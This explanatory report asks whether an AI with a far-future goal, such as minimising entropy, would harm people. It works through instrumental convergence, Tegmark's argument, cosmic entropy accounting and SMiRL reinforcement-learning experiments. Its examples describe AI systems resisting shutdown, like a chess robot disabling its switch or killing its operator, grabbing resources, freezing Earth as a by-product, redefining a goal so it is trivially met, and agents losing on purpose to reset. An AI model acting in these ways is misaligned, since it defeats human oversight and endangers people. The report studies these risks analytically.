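# Would an AI with a goal for the far future of the universe treat people as an obstacle? Entropy, fixed outcomes and instrumental convergence

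## Background: final goals, means, and goals set for the whole universe

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will favour many of the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. It has drawn attention mainly for what it implies about AI systems far more capable than people, and it applies most strongly to aims that have no natural stopping point. Some of those aims concern the whole universe. For example, an AI might have the task of keeping the universe's entropy as low as possible, or of making one distant outcome certain, such as a particular monument still standing in a billion years. (Thermodynamic entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's large-scale description; a gas spread through a room has more of it than the same gas packed into one corner.) Neither task is about people, and this report asks whether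 an AI pursuing one would treat them as an obstacle.

Several writers have concluded that an AI of this kind would seriously endanger people even if it bore them no ill will. Their reasoning starts from ideas economists use to describe choice.

### Goals, utility and time

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from about 2016 in an online reference work on AI safety, gives the example of plane tickets, which travellers buy because they want to be somewhere else, without any built-in desire for tickets. Similarly, an AI could gather resources without a separate drive to own things.

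To compare plans, theorists give the agent a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Since plans rarely have certain results, the agent weights each number by the probability of the outcome and adds up:

$$EU(\text{plan}) = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{plan}) \times U(\text{outcome})$$

It then picks the plan with the highest total, its expected utility.

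In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) gave the usual economic argument for describing a future AI this way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and spend money without ever ending up better off, and other people can profit from these inconsistent preferences. Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite itself would find and remove such faults until it behaved much like a maximiser of expected utility. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) was less sure about the last step, because an agent that never meets a shrewd bookmaker loses little by holding inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

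Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot, and with some made-up numbers it also shows how the time a goal covers affects the robot's choice. The robot's utility function counts games won, and it wins one game a day. Its owner plans to switch it off tonight. If the robot plays today and lets itself be switched off, it gets one win. If it spends today disabling the switch, it wins nothing today, but with probability 0.9 it succeeds and wins a game every day from tomorrow on.

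What the robot should do depends on its horizon, meaning how far into the future outcomes count for it. If only today counts, acceptance scores 1 and resistance scores 0. If the next 30 days count, acceptance still scores 1, while resistance scores 0.9 × 29, or 26.1. A discount factor has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off: it is a number from 0 to 1 by which each further time step reduces the weight of a reward. Call it γ. Over an endless run of days, resistance is worth

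$$0.9\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{0.9\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which exceeds 1 as soon as γ is above about 0.53. The robot values chess in the same way throughout the example. Only the amount of future that counts has changed, and a goal for the long-run state of the universe places nearly all its weight on the future.

### Intelligence does not settle the goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so knowing how intelligent a possible mind is tells us almost nothing about what it ultimately wants. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. If he is right, a machine intelligent enough to reshape a galaxy might still keep a silly goal.

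Bostrom compares the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact and still keep an odd goal. The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, as long as an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs might prompt it to do. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still be a superb planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what an AI will do.

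The thesis has exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns which minds are possible, not how easily engineers could give an AI the goal they intend. Bostrom suspected that they would find it easier to build in a goal like calculating the digits of pi than anything resembling human values.

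The best-known illustration predates the thesis. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team gives it this goal through a mistake in designing its goal system, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal.

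### Means that serve almost any goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings the following year, offers a reason why an AI like the one in the paperclip story would want so much. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would model and improve themselves, clarify their goals and write them down as utility functions, and act more and more like the rational agents of economics. They would guard their utility functions against modification and their measurements of utility against corruption. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

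Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people file tax returns, but we don't say they have a drive to do so. In his own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because reaching them would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He named five, which match the earlier list fairly well.

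| Bostrom's instrumental goal | Closest drive in Omohundro | Why it helps with most final goals |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-protection | An agent that still exists later can still work for its goal |
| Goal-content integrity | Protection of the utility function | A later self with other goals would neglect the present ones |
| Cognitive enhancement | Self-improvement, rational behaviour | Better reasoning finds better plans |
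| Technological perfection | Efficient use of resources | The same matter and energy yield more of what the agent values |
| Resource acquisition | Acquisition of resources | Space, time, matter and usable energy can serve almost any project |

Neither author thought agents would always pursue these goals. An agent might, for example, change one of its own final goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

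Arguments about the universe rely mostly on resource acquisition, which can be useful even to an AI with a goal that sounds small. Arbital gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Suppose the AI has a plan that keeps the button down with probability 0.999. Using the mass and energy of one more star for fortifications and repairs could raise the probability to 0.9999, so the AI always has a use for another star. Bostrom adds that expansion would take few resources with mature technology. Once an agent can build a self-repairing, self-copying spacecraft, a single successful launch could gradually bring a large part of the observable universe within the agent's reach, provided no other intelligent life is already there.

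An agent whose goal leaves people out can harm them because it gives their lives no weight when it compares plans. Omohundro (2013) returned to the chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the robot expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and its utility function, which is only about chess, gives murder no penalty. Omohundro also observed that an agent can get resources held by others through trade, but also through theft, domination or killing.

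People can be at risk even if they don't threaten the AI, because their bodies, farms and cities take up matter and energy it could use. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, who described people from such a machine's standpoint as "atoms it can use for something else".

### Tegmark's argument

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) applied this reasoning to the whole universe. The paper discusses the hope for a "friendly AI", a superintelligence that would safeguard humanity and its values and keep doing so as it improved itself. Tegmark doubted that it would keep its goals, but his argument about the universe raises the more basic question of whether anyone can state a goal for the entire future.

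Tegmark begins with goals that AI researchers already use. Winning a chess game, or driving a car legally to an address, is a clear goal because the setting and the time are limited. The future of life in the universe has no limits except the laws of physics. Quantum effects aside, he writes, a truly well-defined goal on that scale would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But there may be no definite end of time in physics, and an arrangement that an AI achieved earlier would typically not last. It is also unclear which arrangement anyone should prefer.

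Tegmark sees a problem with giving an AI a good goal, such as happiness or a meaningful life for everyone. He argues that words like "good", "beautiful" and "happy" get their meaning from human evolution, and a superintelligence might find that they have no rigorous definition. A function for "goodness" would have to assign a value to each of more than a googolplex of possible particle arrangements (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros). The vast majority of these contain no stars, planets or people, so we can't judge from human experience how good they are.

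Some functions of the particle arrangement do seem to have exact definitions. Tegmark lists entropy; the fraction of all matter in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*; the computational capacity of the universe; an AI's ability to predict the future; and the amount of consciousness, on a theory that identifies consciousness with integrated information. Another candidate is "causal entropy", which Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed as a stand-in for the range of futures open to an agent. Tegmark rejects maximal entropy as a goal. A closed system tends toward it anyway and, without gravity, ends in heat death, a uniform state in which nothing changes. Minimal entropy is an equally well-defined goal because it uses the same quantity.

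According to Tegmark, the only goals people could then program that are sure to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent are goals in physical quantities alone. Nothing suggests that such a goal would also guarantee humanity's survival. Humans appear to be a historical accident, and they are not the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem. This implies that some other arrangement of the matter in people would score higher on whichever quantity the AI pursues. Tegmark concludes that a superintelligence with an exactly defined goal could serve that goal better by getting rid of humanity.

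### Where the argument could break

That conclusion is about what would raise the AI's score. Several other things must be true before it becomes a prediction about what happens to people.

Someone would first have to build an AI that holds such a goal and pursues it consistently. The orthogonality thesis shows at most that such an AI is possible, and Arbital cautions that a claim of instrumental convergence describes the space of possible agents and does not predict what any laboratory will build. *AI prediction case study 5* uses humans to test the claim that AIs in general would have Omohundro's drives. Because people are intelligent but do not maximise expected utility and seldom work at becoming more rational, it argues that the claim needs extra assumptions.

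An AI would also have to expect harming people to serve its goal better than its other options, not just better than doing nothing. In Arbital's example, a traveller can reach San Francisco on a $20,000 ticket, but a $400 ticket also gets her there and leaves her money for other things. Eliminating people might likewise help an AI, but a plan that used fewer resources, perhaps trading with them or leaving them alone, might help it more. Bostrom makes the same comparison when he warns that an AI that calculates pi would turn against humanity if it expected to calculate more digits by destroying the species than by continuing to cooperate.

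People might stand in the AI's way by threatening to switch it off, by building a rival, or merely by occupying matter it could use. Each gives the AI a different reason to act. People who cannot affect the outcome are no threat, though they may still be raw material. Bostrom mostly considers an agent with no serious rivals, and he concedes that uncertainty about other powerful agents complicates its reasons for acting in ways nobody fully understands.

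All of this depends on exactly what the goal is. Making paperclips takes metal and energy, and more of both means more paperclips. But one of the exceptions listed on LessWrong Wiki is an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, which gives it a reason to limit its own growth. Whether an AI that minimises entropy would seek more resources or limit its growth is a question about physics. The answer depends on which entropy the AI has to minimise, where, and over what period.

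## What minimising entropy would ask an AI to do

Physics and information theory each define a quantity called entropy. An AI that minimised physical entropy would mostly deal with stars and black holes. If it minimised information-theoretic entropy instead, it might start with people, because they are hard to predict.

### Two formulas, several goals

Boltzmann's formula for thermodynamic entropy is

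$$S = k \ln W,$$

where W is the number of microscopic arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. The logarithm makes entropies add up. Two boxes of gas with W₁ and W₂ arrangements have W₁ × W₂ between them, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Cosmologists usually keep k as the unit and write an entropy as, say, 10<sup>80</sup> k.

Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution:

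$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a household robot has to minimise the Shannon entropy, H, of its owner's location, and the owner is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms. H is then 3 bits. The robot can reduce it to zero by locking the owner in the kitchen or, if the probabilities represent the robot's own beliefs, by putting a camera in every room. Neither step changes the thermodynamic entropy of the house much. Three bits correspond to about 3 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and the owner's body heat adds about 10<sup>22</sup> times as much every second. Researchers who have rewarded agents for low entropy have used Shannon's kind, but Tegmark's goal for the universe concerns thermodynamic entropy.

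With one bit counted as k ln 2, the two formulas agree when the probabilities range over microscopic arrangements and all W arrangements are equally likely. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues point out in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) that the various definitions match only under certain assumptions, and that none is general enough for everything the universe contains.

Even within physics, the goal of minimising entropy is ambiguous. An AI could try to calculate entropy from the exact probability of every microscopic arrangement in a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. The fundamental laws of motion take each exact state to one later state and never merge two states into one. A fixed card shuffle does the same. If a pack began in one of ten possible orders, it ends in one of ten possible orders, with the same ten probabilities. The exact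 entropy therefore never changes, and an AI that minimised it over a closed universe would give every plan the same score.

Physicists get an entropy that rises by grouping together arrangements that look alike at some chosen level of detail, such as all those with the same temperature and density in each cubic centimetre. Tegmark meant this coarse-grained entropy when he listed entropy among the definable quantities. An AI that was free to choose the level of detail could pick one so fine that each group contained only one arrangement. W would then be 1 and S would be k ln 1, which is zero, so the AI would have fully achieved its goal without making any physical change.

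The choice is fairly uncontroversial for ordinary gases but harder for gravity. In *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, Egan and Lineweaver (2009) note that nobody yet knows the entropy of a general gravitational field, so they count gravitational entropy only in the two cases they can calculate, black holes and a uniform background of gravitons (the hypothetical particles of gravity). Profumo and colleagues concede that earlier studies of cosmic entropy relied on large approximations and some loose reasoning. Tegmark's claim that an entropy goal would stay well defined as an AI grew more intelligent therefore looks too strong, since better physics could change what the AI ought to count.

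### Slowing a rise that nothing can stop

By the second law of thermodynamics, the coarse-grained entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from chance fluctuations. An AI trying to minimise total entropy can therefore only slow its growth.

Another choice is what to count in the total entropy. Egan and Lineweaver apply the second law to the universe in two ways. One follows a region that expands along with space. The other counts everything inside the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which light setting out now will never reach us, and adds an entropy for the horizon itself. In the second, the horizon has an entropy of 2.6 × 10<sup>122</sup> k and its entire contents about 10<sup>103</sup> k, so all the matter an AI could ever touch would contribute a negligible share of the total. The AI would still prefer some plans to others, because a maximiser compares plans by their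 differences, and any amount that is the same under every plan cancels out.

A goal for one region is easier to satisfy because the AI can export entropy, as a refrigerator does when it cools food and warms the kitchen. If the goal covered only Earth, the AI could chill the planet and dump the heat into space, and everything warm and wet would count against its score. Seventy kilograms of water at room temperature has about 270,000 joules per kelvin of entropy, and cooling it close to absolute zero would remove nearly all of that. A local goal is therefore worse for people than a universal one, because it penalises their body heat but not the heat sent elsewhere.

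What minimising entropy would require depends on the period as much as the place. Ćirković's *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* traces the idea of heat death to Hermann Helmholtz in 1854. Egan and Lineweaver estimate that the largest black holes evaporate after about 10<sup>110</sup> seconds and leave a universe of thin radiation. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) applies a theoretical upper bound on entropy to the region that is now the observable universe and finds that the bound levels off near 10<sup>123</sup> k.

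If every course of action ends in the same equilibrium, an AI that scores only the final state has no reason to do anything. It gets the same number whether it dismantles the galaxy or sits idle. An AI that scores entropy at a fixed date T does have something to do, because its actions affect S(T). A third version adds up the shortfall from the maximum over all time:

$$\int_0^\infty \left[S_{\max} - S(t)\right] dt$$

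Here delay is valuable in itself, and every store of energy that stays usable for another billion years adds to the score. So three goals that sound alike would lead an AI to do nothing, to save energy until a deadline, or to save it for as long as physics allows. The case for doing nothing also depends on the universe having one unavoidable end state, which is uncertain. Profumo and colleagues stress that a finite event horizon requires dark energy, the cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, to stay constant for ever.

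### The accounts of people, Earth and the Sun

Heat released at temperature T carries entropy equal to its energy divided by T. A steady source therefore produces entropy at a rate of roughly its power divided by the temperature at which it releases heat. For radiation this rule is off by a factor of order one, but that hardly matters here because the sources differ by many powers of ten.

*The Future of Scientific Simulations* (Vidal, 2008) quotes the cosmologist Eric Chaisson's estimates of energy flow per gram: about 1 erg (a ten-millionth of a joule) per second for a star, 10<sup>4</sup> for a person and 10<sup>10</sup> for a microprocessor. By this estimate, a 70-kilogram person uses 70 watts, close to the usual round figure of 100. The other inputs below are textbook values, with a population of 8 billion. The entropy rates come from simple division, not from published estimates.

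| Source | Power (watts) | Temperature (kelvin) | Entropy per second (joules per kelvin) | Relative to all human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | 300 | 0.33 | – |
| All human bodies | 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 300 | 2.7 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 |
| World energy use | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 300 | 6.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 25 |
| Sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 255 | 4.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 180,000 |
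| The Sun, at its surface | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5,800 | 6.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 25 trillion |

People produce very little entropy compared with the Sun. Gram for gram, they process energy ten thousand times faster than a star does, but the Sun has vastly more mass than all people combined. Killing everyone wouldn't prevent even the small amount in the table. Food is stored sunlight, and if people didn't eat the wheat, mice or fungi would. If nothing grew, the sunlight would fall on bare rock, which would turn it into heat just as thoroughly.

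Coal, oil and uranium would hold their energy for many millions of years if people left them in the ground, so an entropy minimiser has a reason to close power stations. The reason is weak, because if Earth reflected one more percentage point of the sunlight that reaches it, the energy it absorbs would fall by about a hundred times the world's total energy use.

An AI of fairly modest powers might therefore put a large mirror between Earth and the Sun. The mirror would deflect sunlight, most of which would then travel through empty space for a very long time without being absorbed. Earth would freeze and 8 billion people would die as a by-product, although their deaths would contribute almost nothing to the AI's score.

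Stopping fusion in the Sun would prevent far more entropy. The table includes only the entropy of sunlight as it leaves the Sun's surface, and the light produces much more when cold dust absorbs it and re-emits it as infrared. Profumo and colleagues confirm that this process is the largest source of new entropy from matter, black holes aside, since the early universe. But to end the fusion, an AI would have to lift gas off the Sun against its gravity, which would take on the order of 4 × 10<sup>41</sup> joules, about as much energy as the Sun emits in 30 million years.

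The Sun has billions of years of fuel left, so over a long horizon the project could still prevent more entropy than it produces. The obvious power supply is sunlight, and the AI would want to collect as much of it as possible from the start, so Earth could go dark tens of millions of years before the Sun did. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so leaving that share alone would reduce the AI's power supply very little, but the goal itself doesn't require the AI to do so.

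### Black holes dominate the total

On a cosmic scale even stars are minor. The entropy of a simple, non-rotating black hole of mass M is

$$S_{\text{BH}} = \frac{4\pi k G}{\hbar c}\, M^2,$$

where G is the gravitational constant, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Because the mass enters as a square, doubling it quadruples the entropy. The Sun now contains something like 10<sup>58</sup> k. A black hole of the same mass would have 10<sup>77</sup> k.

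Egan and Lineweaver estimated the entropy of the observable universe. They found that supermassive black holes, which sit at the centres of galaxies, contribute 3.1 × 10<sup>104</sup> k, to within roughly a factor of two. All the light in the universe contributes 5.4 × 10<sup>89</sup> k, interstellar and intergalactic gas about 7 × 10<sup>81</sup> k, and stars about 10<sup>81</sup> k. Profumo and colleagues, using newer data on the number of black holes of each mass, also found that supermassive black holes dominate the known total, and put their entropy above 10<sup>100</sup> k. They add that the microscopic origin of black-hole entropy remains an open question, so the largest part of the entropy the AI would be trying to minimise is also among the least understood.

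Dividing energy by temperature also shows why feeding a black hole produces so much entropy. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10<sup>−17</sup> kelvin. One kilogram falling in brings 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, and so adds about 1.5 × 10<sup>33</sup> joules per kelvin of entropy. By the measure in the table, the Sun takes 700 years to produce that much. *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* (2008) likewise finds that matter falling into black holes produces far more entropy than any other known source.

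An AI with a long enough horizon would therefore prioritise keeping matter out of black holes. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, describe ways to do this, although the civilisation they imagine wants to save matter for later use. Stars above about 25 solar masses tend to end as black holes, and roughly 2.5% of the mass that goes into star formation is lost that way. Adding dust to a gas cloud would make it cool quickly and break into smaller pieces, which would form lighter stars. A galaxy that makes about one solar mass of stars a year would need only about a hundred-thousandth of a solar mass of dust annually. The civilisation might also steer stars near the galactic centre so that little matter fell into the black hole there.

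All of this work would happen far from Earth, and none of it is possible soon. The centre of our galaxy is about 26,000 light years away, so an AI trying to minimise entropy in the year 2100 cannot affect anything there by then, and the sunlight that falls on Earth is one of the largest energy flows within its reach. An AI trying to minimise entropy in a trillion years would focus mainly on black holes, but it would need energy and raw materials to reach them, and the nearest supply is the solar system. Both goals put people at risk for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the entropy people produce. Tegmark may be right that a physical goal would be better met without us, but the gain from our absence is so small that it could hardly be the AI's motive.

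### The cost of the AI's own work

The AI has to count the entropy it produces itself. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Dividing by T shows that each erasure adds at least k ln 2 of entropy to the surroundings, whatever their temperature. At that limit, about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> erasures a second would produce as much entropy as all human bodies do.

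Current machines are far less energy-efficient. By Chaisson's figures, a microprocessor uses a million times more energy per gram than a person does, and a data centre that draws one gigawatt warms its surroundings as much as ten million people. An AI that could affect only its own hardware would therefore minimise entropy best by switching itself off, which is an exception to the expectation that agents will try to survive.

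The exception disappears once the AI can reach a large source of entropy, such as a star. Preventing one second of the Sun's entropy production would offset the entropy produced by erasing nearly 10<sup>46</sup> bits at Landauer's limit. An entropy minimiser therefore has good reason to think hard, build a great deal and travel far, because it expects to prevent much more entropy than it produces. So it would seek resources if it planned far enough ahead and were capable enough.

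### The opposite goal

An AI that maximised entropy would try to put everything inside black holes, preferably a single one. *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* gives an entropy of about 8 × 10<sup>120</sup> for a black hole with the mass of the universe, which is more than 10<sup>16</sup> times Egan and Lineweaver's present total for the observable universe. Because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, the AI would gain more by adding matter to a large hole than by making a new small one. Crushing the Sun into a black hole would add 10<sup>77</sup> k, while dropping it into an existing hole of a billion solar masses would add about 2 × 10<sup>86</sup> k.

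People's bodies would count for more under this goal than under the opposite one. Dropping the 70 kilograms of matter in one person, or the same mass of gravel, into that same black hole would add around 7 × 10<sup>57</sup> k of entropy, a sizeable fraction of all the entropy the Sun now contains.

The danger does not seem to depend much on whether the AI wants to maximise or minimise entropy. Human life needs a star that burns slowly and steadily for billions of years, and neither goal gives the AI a reason to keep one. As before, the time period matters, because an AI that wants maximal entropy only in the final state can wait for heat death to arrive on its own, while one that wants it soon has to act. The two goals differ most in how the AI would treat stored energy, which a minimiser would save and a maximiser in a hurry would use up.

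### Why other far-future goals would also hoard energy

Hoarding usable energy makes sense even for many agents that don't care about entropy, because they can act in the distant future only with usable energy that nobody has used up by then. Usable energy exists only while a system's entropy is below its maximum. Physicists call this gap negentropy, and life depends on it. Ćirković credits Henri Poincaré, and later Norbert Wiener, with pointing out that intelligent creatures could not exist without a difference in entropy between past and future.

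People disagree about how best to save energy. Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation could hibernate to stretch its energy supplies and its capacity to shed heat. Sandberg and colleagues used a related idea to suggest that we may see no aliens because advanced civilisations are aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season. They assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources and that computation is a fair measure of what an agent can achieve.

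The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. The background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin, where one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> erasures. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of 2.67 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, because faint radiation from the event horizon will keep it from cooling further. One joule would then be enough for about 4 × 10<sup>52</sup> erasures, roughly 10<sup>30</sup> times as many. Earth's mass-energy alone could then support more computation than burning the whole observable universe could support now.

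A civilisation can avoid some erasure with reversible computing, which keeps enough of each calculation to run it backwards. It still has to erase bits to clear new memory and correct errors. Because of the temperature floor, the gains from waiting eventually stop, so at some point the civilisation should start using its resources. Without that floor, waiting longer would always be better, and it would never use them.

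Sandberg and colleagues argue that discounting the future might not stop an agent from waiting a trillion years. A hibernating civilisation, they say, could measure the delay by its own experience, in which case the wait might seem like an instant. They also expect mature civilisations to face little risk of destruction, which removes one common reason to discount.

In this scenario, the civilisation expands through the universe and takes control of its raw materials before going to sleep. It has a deadline because cosmic expansion will carry most matter permanently out of reach, and typical galaxy clusters will be isolated within roughly 120 billion years. An AI that followed this plan would therefore have to acquire resources long before it used them.

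An AI that wanted to save energy for later might not need to put out the stars. Over its life, a star like the Sun radiates less than 0.1% of its mass, and Sandberg and colleagues conclude that starlight is a small loss to anyone who can convert matter into energy directly. An entropy minimiser, however, would want to prevent that starlight. An AI could therefore treat the Sun quite differently under these two goals, even though both reward thrift, and its choice would depend partly on its technology.

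Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the case for waiting contains a mistake. It assumes that a civilisation must dump the entropy from its computers into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of other places to put it. Take two bodies at different temperatures. A heat engine between them can power a machine that erases bits and pushes the entropy into the cooler body, until the temperatures are equal. If the pair starts with entropy S and could hold at most S<sub>max</sub>, both in units of k, the number of bits it can erase is

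$$\frac{S_{\max} - S}{\ln 2}.$$

This formula does not include the background temperature. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error whether it is used now or in a trillion years, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

Bennett and colleagues do find one situation in which patience pays. Suppose the civilisation has exhausted every internal difference in its matter, and all it has left is a uniform store that is warmer than the background. The number of erasures it can get from the store is then

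$$N = \frac{C\,(x - 1 - \ln x)}{k \ln 2},$$

where C is the store's heat capacity and x is its temperature divided by that of the background. With a store at 300 kelvin and a background at 3, x is 100 and the bracket comes to about 94. If the civilisation waits until the background reaches 0.3 kelvin, the bracket comes to about 992. A greedy civilisation that runs its engine at 3 kelvin and then exploits each tiny drop in temperature as it comes ends up with almost nothing beyond the original 94.

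Even then it doesn't have to wait, because it can use inert matter to build an insulated box around some of the background radiation. The trapped radiation is already colder than the civilisation's own store, so a heat engine can immediately run between the two and move the entropy from erased bits into the box. Because none of that entropy escapes into open space, the civilisation can still reverse the step later and loses nothing by acting early. It can repeat this for as long as it can find more matter. It has to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the differences within it. The falling temperature of space gives it an extra incentive to take control of matter, including cold, uniform matter that would otherwise be useless.

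The reply's thermodynamic argument is more convincing than the original's, because the present universe plainly has large temperature differences left to exploit. The reply's conclusion about the very distant future is less secure, because Bennett and colleagues ignore how a real expanding universe grows in volume and how its radiation thins. They warn that a more realistic treatment could undermine both their argument and the one they criticise.

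What the two sides agree on matters more for people than their dispute. On either view, an agent with plans for the far future wants to control as much matter as it can, and it can never use the energy that others burn today. The reply may even be more worrying, because it says that control, in the relevant sense, means being able to stop every process that wastes usable energy, and a living body is such a process. Bennett and colleagues do hope, half in jest, that a powerful civilisation would keep a few stars burning as public art, which would use only a small share of its total resources.

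They also point out that their argument applies equally to a civilisation that wants to move matter into particular configurations, such as a galaxy-sized art project, where friction takes the place of computing errors. A monument that has to stand for a billion years would need repairs, which would draw on the same limited store.

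## Experiments with agents rewarded for low entropy

Since 2019 several research groups have trained agents to keep Shannon entropy low in video games and small simulations. These experiments show how agents learn to deal with moving things when low entropy is their main or only source of reward. Some agents hid from the moving things, some watched them, and some froze or shot them, depending largely on which entropy the researchers rewarded them for lowering. The agents move a game character or a dot on a grid, so we can't infer from them how an AI would handle a star.

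All the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and gradually adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Training consists of many episodes, each a fresh run of the same game. A state describes the game at one moment. Visitation entropy is the Shannon entropy of the distribution of states that occur while the agent acts, and it is low when the game is usually in one of a few states.

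### A reward for familiar states

An agent can't calculate its visitation entropy exactly, because it doesn't know the true distribution of the states its policy leads to. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMIRL*, replaced the true distribution with an estimate. Their method, surprise minimizing reinforcement learning or SMiRL, repeats four steps:

1. The agent fits a probability distribution to the states it has seen so far in the episode.
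2. It acts and observes the next state.
3. It earns the logarithm of the probability that the fitted distribution gave to that state.
4. It adds the state to its record and fits the distribution again.

Suppose the owner of the household robot from the discussion of Shannon entropy has been in the kitchen for nine of the last ten steps and in the study for one. At the next step, the robot earns log₂ 0.9, or −0.15, if the owner is in the kitchen and log₂ 0.1, or −3.32, if the owner is in the study, so it earns more when the owner stays in the kitchen.

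To see how this reward is related to entropy, let d be the true distribution of states and p the fitted one. The agent's average surprise, which is its average reward with the sign reversed, splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_s d(s)\log p(s) = -\sum_s d(s)\log d(s) + \sum_s d(s)\log\frac{d(s)}{p(s)}$$

The first part is the entropy of d. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how badly p fits d. It can't be negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x, so the sum of d ln(p/d) is at most the sum of p − d, which is zero. Average surprise is therefore an upper bound on entropy, and the two are equal when the model is perfect. An agent that collects more reward lowers the bound. If the owner spends 90% of the time in the kitchen but the robot's model gives each of the two rooms a probability of one half, the average surprise is 1 bit and the entropy is 0.47 bits.

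In practice the models are crude. For Tetris, SMiRL gives each of the board's 40 squares its own probability of being full and treats the squares as independent. If the board alternated between a chequerboard and its inverse, the visitation entropy would be 1 bit, because there are only two states. But every square would be full half the time, so the surprise under SMiRL's model would be 40 bits at each step.

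Even the true figure of 1 bit is odd, because the next board is completely predictable. Visitation entropy ignores the order of events, so it counts regular change as disorder. A person who followed the same timetable every day would still raise the entropy by moving about.

### What SMiRL agents learned

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in worlds they call unstable, where disruptive things happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, pieces keep falling, and in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. In other tests, a simulated humanoid robot slides towards a cliff, rides a treadmill that carries it backwards, or stands on a narrow pedestal while boxes fly at it.

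None of the agents were rewarded for playing well. In Tetris, SMiRL still learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, doing about as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. A nearly empty board has fewer possible arrangements than a full one, so clearing rows keeps the game familiar. In Doom the agents learned to dodge fireballs, and the robot learned to brace itself at the cliff edge and to stay on the pedestal. Agents rewarded for novelty instead piled up increasingly varied blocks in Tetris and sent the robot off the cliff.

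The researchers also compared each method's entropy estimate with that of an agent acting at random. SMiRL lowered the estimate by 43.1 in one Doom scenario, 7.3 in the other and 11.9 in Tetris. A novelty-seeking method changed it by less than 2 in all three, because these worlds already supply plenty of novelty. In the Atari game River Raid, SMiRL's estimate was 5.8 higher than the random agent's, but in Assault, another Atari game, SMiRL lowered the estimate by hiding on the left of the screen and shooting ships.

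SMiRL agents can also accept surprise now to have less of it later. One maze had enemies that chased the agents and a safe room behind doors that changed position every episode. Searching for the doors was more surprising than staying put, but the agents learned to do it when the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places. Without the bonus, they didn't explore enough to find the room.

SMiRL agents did not always try to survive. The appendix reports that in Doom they learned to end the episode as soon as they could, because that returned them to a familiar starting scene. In Tetris they could keep entropy low by quickly stacking every piece in one tower and losing. The researchers had to make the Doom character invulnerable, and they changed Tetris so that the board cleared after a loss while the episode and the agent's record continued. The chess robot in the opening example resists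 being switched off because it expects no more wins afterwards, whereas losing served these agents' goal because they expected a fresh start.

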